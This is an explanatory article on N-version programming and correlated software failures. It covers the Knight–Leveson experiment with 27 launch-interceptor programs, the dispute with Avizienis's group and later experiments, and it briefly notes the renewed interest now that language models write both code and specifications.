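# Correlated failures in N-version programming and in independently written specifications

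## What N-version programming and specification checks assume

N-version programming is a way to build software that keeps working when part of it is wrong. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the programs on the same input, and a voter passes on the majority output. N is the number of programs, usually two or three. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1977–78. Engineers have since used it mainly where a mistake could kill people, such as in aircraft controls, railway signalling and nuclear reactor monitoring.

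N-version programming was modeled on hardware redundancy. Engineers already ran one calculation on three identical circuits and took the majority result, because circuits break more or less at random and seldom break together. Software does not wear out. Its mistakes are there from the time it is written, and a copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original, as Avizienis (1990) points out in *Software Fault Tolerance*, so three copies give the same wrong answer. N-version programming therefore has different people write each version. Avizienis finds the idea as early as 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, in an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers" (people, at that date), preferably working by different methods. Babbage wrote in 1837 that if two distinct arrangements of a formula gave the same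 results, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all".

Chen and Avizienis called it a conjecture that independent programming efforts would greatly reduce the chance of identical mistakes. Much of the later work at Los Angeles went into keeping the efforts independent. The programming teams could not talk to each other. They sent written questions to a coordinating team, which replied either to the team that asked or to all of them. Where practical, the teams used different languages, algorithms and tools. These rules were meant to prevent what Avizienis calls "fault leaks", for example through a casual conversation or a flawed manual or compiler that two teams shared. The teams still had to share the description of the task, and Avizienis warned that an ambiguity or omission in it would push otherwise independent teams towards related mistakes.

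### Faults, failures and coincidence

A requirement is an informal statement of what a program should do. For example, a web shop's requirement might be that postage is 5 euros, but free for customers who spend 50 euros or more. A version is a program that someone writes from the requirement. A fault is a mistake in the text of a version, such as "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". A failure is a wrong output or a crash on a particular input. The version with this fault fails only on orders of exactly 50 euros, where it charges postage. If a second version also gets the 50-euro order wrong, that is a coincident failure, even if a different fault caused it.

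Deciding that an output is wrong requires knowing the correct output. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that this requires a statement of intended behaviour complete enough to settle every case, which is rarely available. Experimenters often judge whether a version has failed by comparing its output with that of a trusted reference program instead.

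Littlewood and colleagues attribute the randomness of failures to the inputs, since nobody knows which ones will arrive next. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. A version's failure probability, *p*, is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which it fails, so it depends on how the program is used. For example, if a version fails on baskets of exactly 50 euros, it will fail more often in a shop whose customers like to top up their baskets to that amount.

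Two versions fail independently if knowing that one fails on an input does not change the chance that the other fails on it. If version B fails on one order in a thousand, independence requires that it also fail on one in a thousand of the orders that version A gets wrong. The probability that both fail is then the failure probability of A times that of B (Bishop, 1995, *Review of Software Design Diversity*).

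Littlewood and colleagues complain that this literature uses "independent" to describe both teams that worked apart and failures that are statistically independent. A project manager can have the teams work apart, but nobody can directly control where their programs will fail. The appeal of N-version programming depends on separate work producing statistically independent failures.

### What the vote gains

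Let three versions each fail with probability *p*, independently. The vote fails when at least two of them fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three with probability *p*³, so the vote fails with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.001 this comes to about 3 in a million, about 330 times lower than the failure probability of a single version. The formula counts the vote as failed whenever at least two versions are wrong, even if their wrong outputs differ and the voter finds no majority. Voting reduces the failure probability only when *p* is below 0.5. At 0.5 the vote fails as often as a single version, and above 0.5 it fails more often.

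The calculation was so attractive because it saved testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in a thousand takes about 4,600 test runs without a failure, and each tenfold reduction in that failure rate takes ten times as many runs. Showing a rate of 3 in a million directly would take about one and a half million runs without a failure. If versions failed independently, a developer could test three of them to the one-in-a-thousand standard, in fewer than 14,000 runs altogether, and reach the 3-in-a-million figure by multiplication.

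If the versions always fail together, the vote fails with probability *p*, one in a thousand, and the developer has paid for three programs and got the reliability of one. Even if only one failure in a hundred strikes all three versions at once and the rest are independent, the shared failures alone contribute 10 in a million, and the total is about 13 in a million instead of the 3 given by the formula. The calculation therefore depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* in 1986 and rejected it for their 27 programs.

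### Two versions and a comparison

With two versions there is no majority, so a comparison can only show that something is wrong. This is useful if the system has a safe state to fall back on. If the versions fail independently, both fail on the same input with probability *p*², or one in a million in the example. That is a third of the figure for the three-way vote, because there is one pair that can fail together instead of three. But the system also stops whenever either version fails alone, about twice in a thousand inputs.

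The Airbus A310 used such a pair for its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wing. Simcox (1988) describes the arrangement in *Software Fault Tolerance*. Two teams wrote the control software for two different microprocessors, and a circuit compared the outputs before anything reached the motor. If the programs disagreed, brakes locked the surfaces in place. A crew can land with locked flaps, but flaps that extend on only one wing are dangerous, and the designers wanted less than one dangerous event in a billion hours. By May 1985 the aircraft had flown 750,000 hours with no report of an erroneous movement, but confirming the target would take more than a thousand times as many hours.

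In May 1978, LM Ericsson and the Swedish State Railways began trials in part of the Gothenburg yard of a computer-controlled interlocking, the system that keeps one train out of another's route. *Computer Controlled Interlocking System*, by Andersson and Hagelin, describes a safeguard that used two programs, written by separate teams but run on the same computer. The computer sent the command from one program with the check digits from the other, so that equipment outside it could compare the two results before anything moved. Knight and Leveson report that the signals went to red if the results differed. But both programs worked from a single mathematical description of the safety conditions, which signalling and traffic experts had reviewed in detail and engineers had tried in a simulator. Any mistake they missed would have reached both programs, and the comparison could not have revealed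 it.

It is unclear how much anyone relied on the multiplication in practice. The later Airbus A320 also flew with separately written software, but Simcox says that the calculation behind its required failure rate excluded software failures, and Littlewood and colleagues add that its certification did not rely on the separate versions. Boeing decided against the method for its 777 because the isolation rules would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirement. This objection is serious because keeping authors apart may make their slips more diverse but also make each of them more likely to misunderstand the task.

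Developers can also use two versions to test a system before it goes into service. Working out the correct output for thousands of test inputs is slow and expensive, so several authors proposed running both versions on every input and counting an output as correct whenever they agree. Knight and Leveson found that two earlier experiments had judged their programs this way, so an error common to both programs could have been counted as correct. One proposal was even to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists and rely on voting for reliability.

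Disagreement between versions is good evidence that something is wrong. In 1981 a space shuttle launch stopped twenty minutes before lift-off because the backup computer, whose software came from a separate team, could not synchronise with the four main computers. Simcox reports that engineers traced the problem to a fault in the main software. The four main computers ran identical software, so a vote among them would not protect against a fault in it.

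Agreement between versions is harder to interpret than disagreement. If two versions always fail on the same inputs and give the same wrong output, comparing them catches nothing, however many inputs one runs. Two wrong answers are bound to match when a program returns only yes or no, but two versions that return a long list of numbers may both be wrong and still differ.

### Code against a specification

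Code can be checked against a second program or against a specification, which is a precise statement of permitted behaviour that a machine can use to check the code. The older papers use the word more loosely, for the document that the teams programmed from. The coarsest kind of specification is a type, which fixes what sort of value a function takes and what sort it returns. In the web shop, the postage function takes an amount of money and returns an amount of money. This type rules out a version that returns text, but allows one that charges everybody 900 euros for postage.

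More detailed specifications usually have two parts. The precondition is what must be true of the input before the program runs, here that the order total is not negative. The postcondition is what must be true of the output afterwards, here that postage is zero if the total is at least 50 euros and 5 euros otherwise. A verifier accepts the code only if it meets the specification. The verifier may be a type checker, or a proof tool that tries to establish that every input satisfying the precondition leads to an output satisfying the postcondition. A successful proof is a much stronger check than running two versions side by side, because it covers all permitted inputs, including those nobody thought to test. For example, the proof would fail if the code made postage free only for totals of "more than 50" euros.

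A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is what the shop wanted. Suppose a customer orders goods for 55 euros and uses a 10-euro voucher, and the requirement leaves unclear whether she has spent 55 euros, which would earn her free postage, or 45, which would not. The shop means 45. If the programmer takes it to be 55 and the specification writer takes it to be 45, the verifier rejects the code and somebody has to ask the shop. If both take it to be 55, the proof succeeds and the shop loses its postage because of a shared error, the same wrong reading of the requirement in both code and specification. A wrong program can also pass because the specification is weak, meaning that it allows too many results. For example, a postcondition that the postage is either 0 or 5 euros would accept both readings.

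So checking code against a specification also compares two readings of one requirement, and for misreadings it has the same limit as the pair of programs in Gothenburg. The early researchers partly saw this and tried to duplicate the specification too. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent before any programming went ahead. In another experiment, Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in three languages, but the same person had written all three, and Knight and Leveson called their independence "syntactic only".

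These methods were long rare because N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, links the new interest in them to large language models, AI systems that can write programs very cheaply. These models can also write types, preconditions and postconditions. A developer can have one model write the code and another write the specification, or give the same model a different prompt for each, and let a verifier compare the results without anyone having read the requirement closely. Whether that deserves more trust than Kelly and Avizienis's three specifications by the same author depends on when agreement between two separately written artifacts is evidence that both are right.

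## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

In the mid-1980s, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had many people write the same program, ran all the programs on the same inputs, and counted how often they failed together. Kelly and Avizienis had already found 21 related faults in their programs at Los Angeles, and Taylor had reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody had yet designed an experiment that could give clear evidence for or against independence.

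### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The task came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers according to rules supplied with the input. It gives the launch signal only if every relevant combination holds. The Research Triangle Institute had used the same task in an earlier experiment and found ambiguities in the requirement. Knight and Leveson drew on that experience to rewrite the requirement, so that poor wording would not explain their results.

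Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, fourteen were working on a bachelor's degree, eight on a master's and four on a doctorate. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered their questions by email. If a question revealed a general flaw in the requirements, they sent the answer to all the students. They allowed the students to consult any textbook, reasoning that two companies working independently might also use the same one.

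Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. A finished version then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, and Knight and Leveson generated a different set of 200 for each version. If ten versions shared a fault and a common test set contained an input that triggered it, all ten would fail, the students would repair them, and a fault that could have caused coincident failures would disappear from the experiment. With separate test sets, some of the ten would probably keep the fault.

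Rounding could also have distorted the count. Two correct programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order may produce results that differ in the last digits, and then one seems to have failed. This had happened in the earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson supplied a function that compares real numbers with limited precision and told all the students to use it.

Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs, using fifteen computers. For each input, a version returns 241 yes-or-no values: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15, and the launch decision. They recorded a failure if any of these values differed from the output of a reference program, or if the version crashed. This is a strict standard, since only the launch decision has an effect outside the program. They estimated that a million inputs correspond to about twenty years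 of service if something unusual appears on the radar every ten minutes.

The reference program came from the earlier experiment, where it had run on several million test cases. A mistake in it could still have made correct versions seem to fail together. But six of the 27 versions agreed with it on all one million inputs, so all six would have had to share the mistake.

### Counting coincident failures

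Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Many of the coincident failures involved versions from both universities, so shared lectures cannot explain them all. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and a particular Irvine version also failed on every one of them. That Irvine version failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Another Virginia version failed 71 times, each time together with the same two Irvine versions.

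To compare the total with what chance would produce, Knight and Leveson estimated the failure probability of each version, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, by dividing its number of failures by a million. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability that only the first version fails is the same product with *p*₁ in place of (1 − *p*₁), which equals *P*₀*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁). Adding up the corresponding terms for all 27 versions gives *P*₁, the probability that exactly one version fails. What remains is the probability that two or more fail:

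*Pmore* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁.

With the published failure counts, *P*₀ comes to about 0.98117, *P*₁ to 0.01871 and *Pmore* to 0.000127. Independence therefore predicts about 127 inputs on which two or more versions fail, and Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, ten times as many. The excess is far greater for inputs that defeated three or more versions, as a calculation from the same counts shows:

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
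|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three | 0.5 | 343 |
| Four or more | less than 0.01 | 361 |

Both columns have the same total number of failures, so when failures cluster on a few inputs, more inputs have no failures. About a fifth of all failures happened on an input on which another version also failed. If the versions had failed independently, that share would have been little more than one in a hundred.

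A formal test asks how far the observed number could stray from 127 by luck. If *n* is the number of inputs and *K* the number on which two or more versions fail, then

*z* = (*K* − *n* *Pmore*) / √(*n* *Pmore* (1 − *Pmore*))

measures the distance between observation and expectation in standard deviations, which here are about 11 inputs each. A *z* above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51. (Recalculating from their published counts gives about 100.2, a difference of no consequence.) Shape of Code, which also arrives at 127 expected inputs, notes that this test uses an approximation that has problems when probabilities are close to zero, but that the gap is far too large for this to matter.

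The calculation assumes that a version has the same chance of failing on every input. Although a program always fails on the same inputs, Knight and Leveson justified this assumption on the grounds that the inputs were random and nobody knew beforehand where the faults were, so any input was as likely as any other to hit one. The test rejects independence but doesn't provide an alternative. One candidate is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer, an idea that Eckhardt and Lee had turned into a probability model in 1985.

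Knight and Leveson described their result as "conditional on the application that we used" and said they did not know whether it extended to other programs. Their versions were at most about a thousand lines long, so the result applied only to small pieces of a large system. In the manuscript, they suggested deferring N-version programming in crucial systems until there was further evidence, but in the journal version they suggested this only for systems whose reliability analysis had assumed independent failures.

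### What the vote was still worth

Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of 19, based on the published counts. A single version fails on average on about 700 inputs in a million (0.0007), and a three-version system on about 37 in a million (0.00004). The second figure is an average over the 2,925 ways to choose three versions out of 27. If exactly two versions fail on an input, 25 of these systems fail, because the two can be combined with any of the other 25 versions. If eight versions fail, 588 systems fail. The average comes from adding up these counts over all 1,255 inputs.

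If the same versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, a roughly 640-fold gain. A developer who tested each version separately and multiplied the failure rates would have predicted a rate more than thirty times too low. The error is about as large for a pair of versions whose outputs are compared. Both versions of an average pair failed on 13 inputs in a million, compared with the 0.4 expected under independence.

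Even the factor of 19 depends heavily on one bad program, which accounts for half of all the failures in the experiment and is easily outvoted if the other two versions are sound. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) recalculated the averages without that program, and the gain fell to a factor of 11.

### Objections to the programmers and the process

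Avizienis, at UCLA, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment in a series of papers. Their main claim was that rigorously applying their own method would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their view, the experiment had not tested N-version programming at all. Avizienis wrote that its numbers measured only the quality of a "casual programming process" and of "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson answered the criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

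The use of students is a weakness, but the critics had used students too. The critics' students had worked in pairs, for pay, during a summer free of classes and for two weeks longer, but Knight and Leveson did not see why any of these differences should make similar mistakes less likely. In their own experiment, professional experience had not prevented coincident failures. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of it, and that version's failures coincided with those of a version by a Virginia student who had none. Knight and Leveson even thought that students might make more random mistakes than professionals, which would make the students' failures less alike.

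Some evidence supports the other side. Bishop describes a project in which teams of experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Running the programs against each other revealed only faults caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirement. Evidently, professionals with good quality control can avoid most design and coding errors on a small task. But two of the faults were common to two of the three versions, because all the teams had read the same requirement.

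Avizienis also objected that the experiment lacked the isolation rules and the communication protocol that his laboratory had developed. Knight and Leveson replied that their protocol was identical and that they had enforced isolation in the same way. They added that some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, and that all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities. Casual conversation between programmers on the same campus is a poor explanation for faults that appeared on both.

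Critics also complained that the task was too small to leave room for diversity. The requirement took up 6 pages, and a student could satisfy it with 327 lines of code. In the experiment the critics preferred, programmers worked from a 64-page document and wrote programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both tasks were tiny by the standards of industry, where a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more. The 64-page document was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. The Los Angeles team had itself reported that it had overspecified part of the logic and that programmers generally worked through the diagrams from top to bottom. The shorter document better met Avizienis's own rule that such documents should leave programmers the widest possible choice of method.

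The dispute about testing was partly a misunderstanding. The students had already tested their own programs, and the acceptance test of 200 inputs served only to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment. Joseph called this test too small for critical software, and a program that fails on one input in a thousand would indeed pass 200 random tests about four times in five. But Knight and Leveson did not want to use many more inputs, because that would have removed the faults they meant to study.

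Kelly suggested that related faults are a feature of versions that nobody has tested systematically, in which case thorough testing would solve the problem. Knight and Leveson cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They thought this plausible, because people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. The results from Los Angeles are consistent with this. There was one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, and another among the 5 that later testing uncovered, although inspection then found 6 more that were all different. Bishop reports a similar pattern from another reactor project, where faults in the requirement were 12 of the 104 found in total, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. These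 counts are small, but they suggest that ordinary testing is better at removing one programmer's slips than at removing mistakes that several people share.

Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. If two of three versions are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and passes on no wrong answer, so Joseph would not count this as a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a program that produces no output when it should has failed under any accepted definition, and that otherwise one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it always abort. Joseph's distinction is sensible for a railway signal, which can turn red when there is no majority. In this experiment, however, it did not affect the results. Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 values, so that two versions with errors in different values could no longer defeat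 the correct one, and got identical results. This implies that when two versions defeated the vote, they had at least one wrong value in common.

Bishop thinks the launch interceptor task could be "something of a 'worst case'" and that other programs might show less dependence. The program joins many of its conditions with OR, so one true condition can hide a mistake in another, and the mistakes of several versions tend to show up on the same inputs. The reply does not address this doubt.

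### The experiments at UCLA and NASA

The critics also said that their own experiments had come out differently. Knight and Leveson compared the published figures in their reply:

| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average failure rate, one version | Average failure rate, three versions | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | Rejected |
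| Chen (UCLA) | 7 | 32 | Not reported | 0.10 | Not tested |
| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Six languages (UCLA) | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | Rejected |

Kelly may have picked difficult inputs on purpose, so his failure rates are hard to compare with the others. The critics relied mostly on the six-language experiment, in which each team wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner in a different programming language. The critics reported that identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that this is not evidence about independence, because different faults can make two versions fail on the same input. Many of the faults that caused coincident failures in their own experiment had looked unrelated. Only a count of failures can show whether the versions failed independently, and the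 Los Angeles team had not published one.

The NASA experiment did count failures. In 1985 twenty teams at four universities each wrote a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may break in flight. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues analysed the versions, which sixty programmers had developed and certified, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). According to Knight and Leveson, the teams followed a method closely related to the one used at Los Angeles, but the group still rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports that as many as eight versions failed together on some inputs. Knight and Kelly were both in the group, so Kelly, one of the critics, had co-authored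 a result much like the one he disputed.

However, the NASA teams worked from an unclear requirement. Bishop reports that they asked an average of 150 questions each. Fewer than 12% of the 61 distinct faults found in system testing were correlated, according to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and the only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the requirement. But Knight and Leveson had found no shared fault that they could attribute to their own requirement. So the NASA result is good evidence that a disciplined process does not guarantee independence, but weaker evidence that programs written from a clear requirement would still fail together.

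The gain from voting in the NASA experiment depends on how the results are averaged. The two rates in the table imply a factor of 30, but Bishop gives an unbiased estimate of only 4. Littlewood and colleagues break the data down by sensor state and get factors from 2 to 64. The average is also a poor guide to how any particular triple performs. By Bishop's account, between 60% and 80% of the possible triples masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while one in ten cut the failure rate by 20% or less. A developer who buys three versions gets only one triple and cannot tell beforehand how well it will mask failures.

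Later results were more favorable to the critics. Bishop describes an experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell in which groups of three flight-control programs failed, on average, about one-thirteenth as often as a single version. After a second acceptance test, 11 of the 12 versions contained no known fault.

The most favourable experiment took place in Hong Kong in 2002. Lyu, one of the original critics, and his colleagues had each of 34 four-person undergraduate teams write a new version of the NASA sensor program from a corrected requirement. Cai and colleagues ran the versions on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, each involving only two versions. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives about 63 expected by chance, so the total was no higher than independence predicts. But the individual pairs did not fail independently.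 One pair failed together 25 times, where chance would give 8, and another never did, where chance would give 17.

Cai and colleagues conclude that three versions were thousands of times more reliable than one. Their simplest estimate, about 15,000 times, divides the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible triples. But two versions that fail together defeat all 32 triples that contain them both. Correcting for this lowers the gain to about 460 times, which is still large. The teams also all had to pass the same acceptance test of about 1,200 inputs, a kind of common filter that Knight and Leveson had avoided. Such a test is useful to a developer because it can remove shared faults, but it makes the experiment harder to interpret, since one cannot tell how many it removed.

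### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming would not be their first choice, but they did not say that nobody should use it. They objected to relying on it for the extreme reliability that aviation requires, usually taken to mean no more than one critical failure in a billion hours of flight. They also complained that Shimeall and Leveson were the only university experimenters who had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on alternatives such as better testing or formal verification.

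In 1997, Les Hatton considered whether a company with a fixed budget should build three versions of ordinary quality or a single version made as well as the state of the art allows. He accepted that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. He nevertheless concluded that voting among three versions improves reliability more than putting extra care into one, and that the advantage of voting grows as the reliability target rises.

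Suppose that the careful version fails ten times less often than an ordinary one. Three ordinary versions are then a better purchase than the careful one if using them together reduces failures by a factor of 19, as in the Knight–Leveson experiment, but a worse one if the factor is 4, as Bishop gives for NASA. The company does not know this factor when it must decide.

Littlewood and colleagues also examine Hatton's assumption that the gain from voting increases as the individual versions get better. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst versions from the Knight–Leveson data one at a time. The gain first fell from 19 to 7, then rose to 59 once ten versions were gone, which on the whole supports Hatton. The NASA data support the opposite. When no sensor broke during a run, the versions failed on fewer than one input in ten thousand, and voting made the system only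 2 to 5 times more reliable. When a sensor did break, the versions failed more often, and voting improved reliability by a factor of between 3 and 64. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their modelling showed that dependence between versions can rise or fall as the versions improve, and that it is very hard to predict which will happen.

Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion to Hatton's. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, reports that in 2001 Sha asked whether a team with limited time should write one reliable program or three that vote, and that he almost always favoured the single program.

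Bishop defends voting without needing the failures of faulty versions to be independent. If two of three versions contain no fault, they outvote the third whenever it fails. When each version has a probability *f* of being free of faults, at least two of the three are faultless with probability *f*²(3 − 2*f*). At *f* = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so three versions are no better than one. At *f* = 0.9 it is 0.97, and the risk of not having two faultless versions is less than a third of the risk that a single version is faulty. The case for voting is therefore most convincing for software that is probably correct already, as Bishop himself remarks. Because his formula multiplies probabilities, it still assumes that one team's success in writing a faultless program is independent of another's, although both teams face the same task and read the same requirement.

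## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Programmers who never speak to each other still work on the same problem. Knight and Leveson asked the students in their 1986 experiment which parts of the task had given them the most trouble, and found the answers "surprisingly similar". This suggests that programs tend to fail together on inputs that are hard for everybody. But the faults in the 27 programs show that two programs can fail on the same input for several reasons, some of which do not require two people to make the same mistake.

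### Shared faults in the 27 programs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 versions. They counted a fault separately for each version that contained it, and twice if a programmer made the same mistake in two similar launch conditions. By their preliminary count, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. The number of faults in a version does not reliably predict how often it fails. The version with the most faults, seven, failed on 883 of the million inputs, while the version that failed most often, on 9,656 inputs, had only three.

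The faults that Knight and Leveson classed as unrelated were ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's return value on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was already in that memory location. That value was sometimes acceptable, and the fault made the version fail on only 607 inputs. Another programmer passed a function the *y* coordinate of the wrong point, which caused 1,297 failures.

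The shared faults were more obscure. Some launch conditions require the program to compare two angles, and four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. In exact arithmetic this works, because the cosine falls continuously from 1 to −1 as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so no two angles in that range have the same cosine. But computers round numbers, and the comparison function that all the programmers had to use was designed to ignore small differences. Near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine changes very little, so different angles have nearly the same cosine. The cosines of 179.95 and 180 degrees, for example, differ by less than 0.0000004, and a comparison that ignores differences below a millionth would treat them as equal.

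This fault made each of the four versions fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight. Presumably the programmers calculated angles differently and so had different borderline cases. Eight is still far more than chance would produce, since the expected number would have been at most about 0.25 if the four versions had failed independently.

Another shared fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to do this is to pick one of the points and measure the angle between the directions to the other two. With the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the angle at (0, 0) is 0 degrees because the other two points are in the same direction, while the angle at (1, 1) is 180 degrees because they are in opposite directions. More than one programmer checked for 0 degrees but not 180.

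This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the fault interacted differently with the rest of each program. The first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, the expected overlap would have been less than 0.01 inputs in the whole experiment.

### Different faults that fail together

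Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced each version's failures to its faults. In some cases they found that programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In others the errors seemed different, yet the versions still failed together more often than chance would explain. Knight and Leveson say this puzzled them at first, because some of the faults were in unrelated parts of the programs.

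Brilliant and colleagues explain these failures by looking at what a program calculates for a particular input, rather than at single statements. Each input takes the program along one path through its code, and the statements on that path together produce the output. A programmer can overlook a special case in several places along the path, and any of these oversights can make the output wrong. They conclude that some special cases cause difficulty in various parts of the solution.

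Suppose two radar points are in exactly the same place. One version divides by the distance between them when it fits a circle around the points, and crashes. Another version fits the circle correctly but later calculates a meaningless angle for the direction from one point to the other, since no such direction exists. Both versions fail whenever two points coincide, even though someone who compared the programs line by line would see no connection between the faults.

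Bishop describes a case from the NASA experiment with aircraft sensors in which two dissimilar faults affected the module that decides which sensors to trust. A version with a fault there uses too many or too few sensors, so its result is wrong. Such failures are likely when a sensor's status changes, so two versions with different faults can fail in the same burst.

Testing can easily miss special cases. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, describes how he and Paul Ammann mapped the inputs on which some of the launch interceptor programs failed. They varied two coordinates in small steps and kept all other inputs fixed. Steps of 0.2 were enough to reveal the region of failures for one fault, but for another they used steps of 0.000001. Inside each region, the program failed at every point they tried. A test input close to such a region but outside it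 does not reveal the fault. In a related experiment, Ammann and Knight took inputs on which a program had failed, changed them slightly and ran the program again. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

Versions can fail together even when their mistakes are unrelated. Bishop and his colleagues found this in a follow-up to the reactor project with teams in England, Norway and Finland. They prepared versions in which they could switch faults on one at a time, and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. They divided this rate by the rate expected if the faults caused failures independently. Most of the high ratios came from known problems in the requirement, but some groups of fault pairs had nearly identical high ratios and no obvious connection.

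The cause was an OR in the logic, which can hide mistakes as it does in the launch interceptor task. Consider a program that shuts down a reactor if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition matters only if all the others are false. Let *P*₀ be the probability of that, and suppose that version A gets its condition wrong with probability *a* and version B with probability *b*, independently of each other and of the other conditions. Then A fails with probability *aP*₀ and B with probability *bP*₀. Both fail with probability *abP*₀, whereas independence would require *abP*₀². The ratio is

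*abP*₀ / (*aP*₀ × *bP*₀) = 1/*P*₀.

If the other conditions in the OR are all false one time in ten, the versions fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, however rare the mistakes are. Bishop compares the OR to a camera shutter that opens for both versions at the same moment. Choosing the largest of several numbers or using an IF statement can have the same effect, because both discard some of the values the program has calculated.

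Bishop thinks that masking could increase coincident failures in the launch interceptor task by a factor of ten or even a hundred. The excess that Knight and Leveson measured is of that size, so masking may account for much of it. But masking cannot explain all coincident failures, because versions of the NASA task also failed together, and that task is mostly arithmetic, with few opportunities for masking.

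### Hard inputs, testing or the requirement

About half of the faults involved more than one program. One of several possible explanations is that some parts of any task are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. The students' answers about what they had found difficult support this, as does the cosine fault, which Knight and Leveson attribute to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis.

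Alternatively, programmers may make many kinds of mistakes but find most of the unusual ones before anyone else sees the program. A compiler or a simple test catches many slips. But a programmer who believes that comparing cosines is as good as comparing angles is unlikely to think of a test that shows otherwise. Shared faults would then make up a larger proportion of the remaining faults than of the original mistakes.

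The faults that Knight and Leveson describe fit this second explanation. The index slip had about a 23% chance of showing up in 200 random inputs like those of the acceptance test, and the forgotten assignment about 11%, while none of the shared faults had more than a 5% chance. But these are only a few faults that the researchers picked as illustrations. The NASA experiment also offers a counterexample. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that faults there appeared in as many as 14 of the 20 programs, yet proper testing easily detected most of the shared ones.

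The requirement may also have misled several programmers at once. Knight and Leveson reject this explanation for their experiment because they had corrected the requirement beforehand and could not attribute any shared fault to an ambiguity, inconsistency or omission in it.

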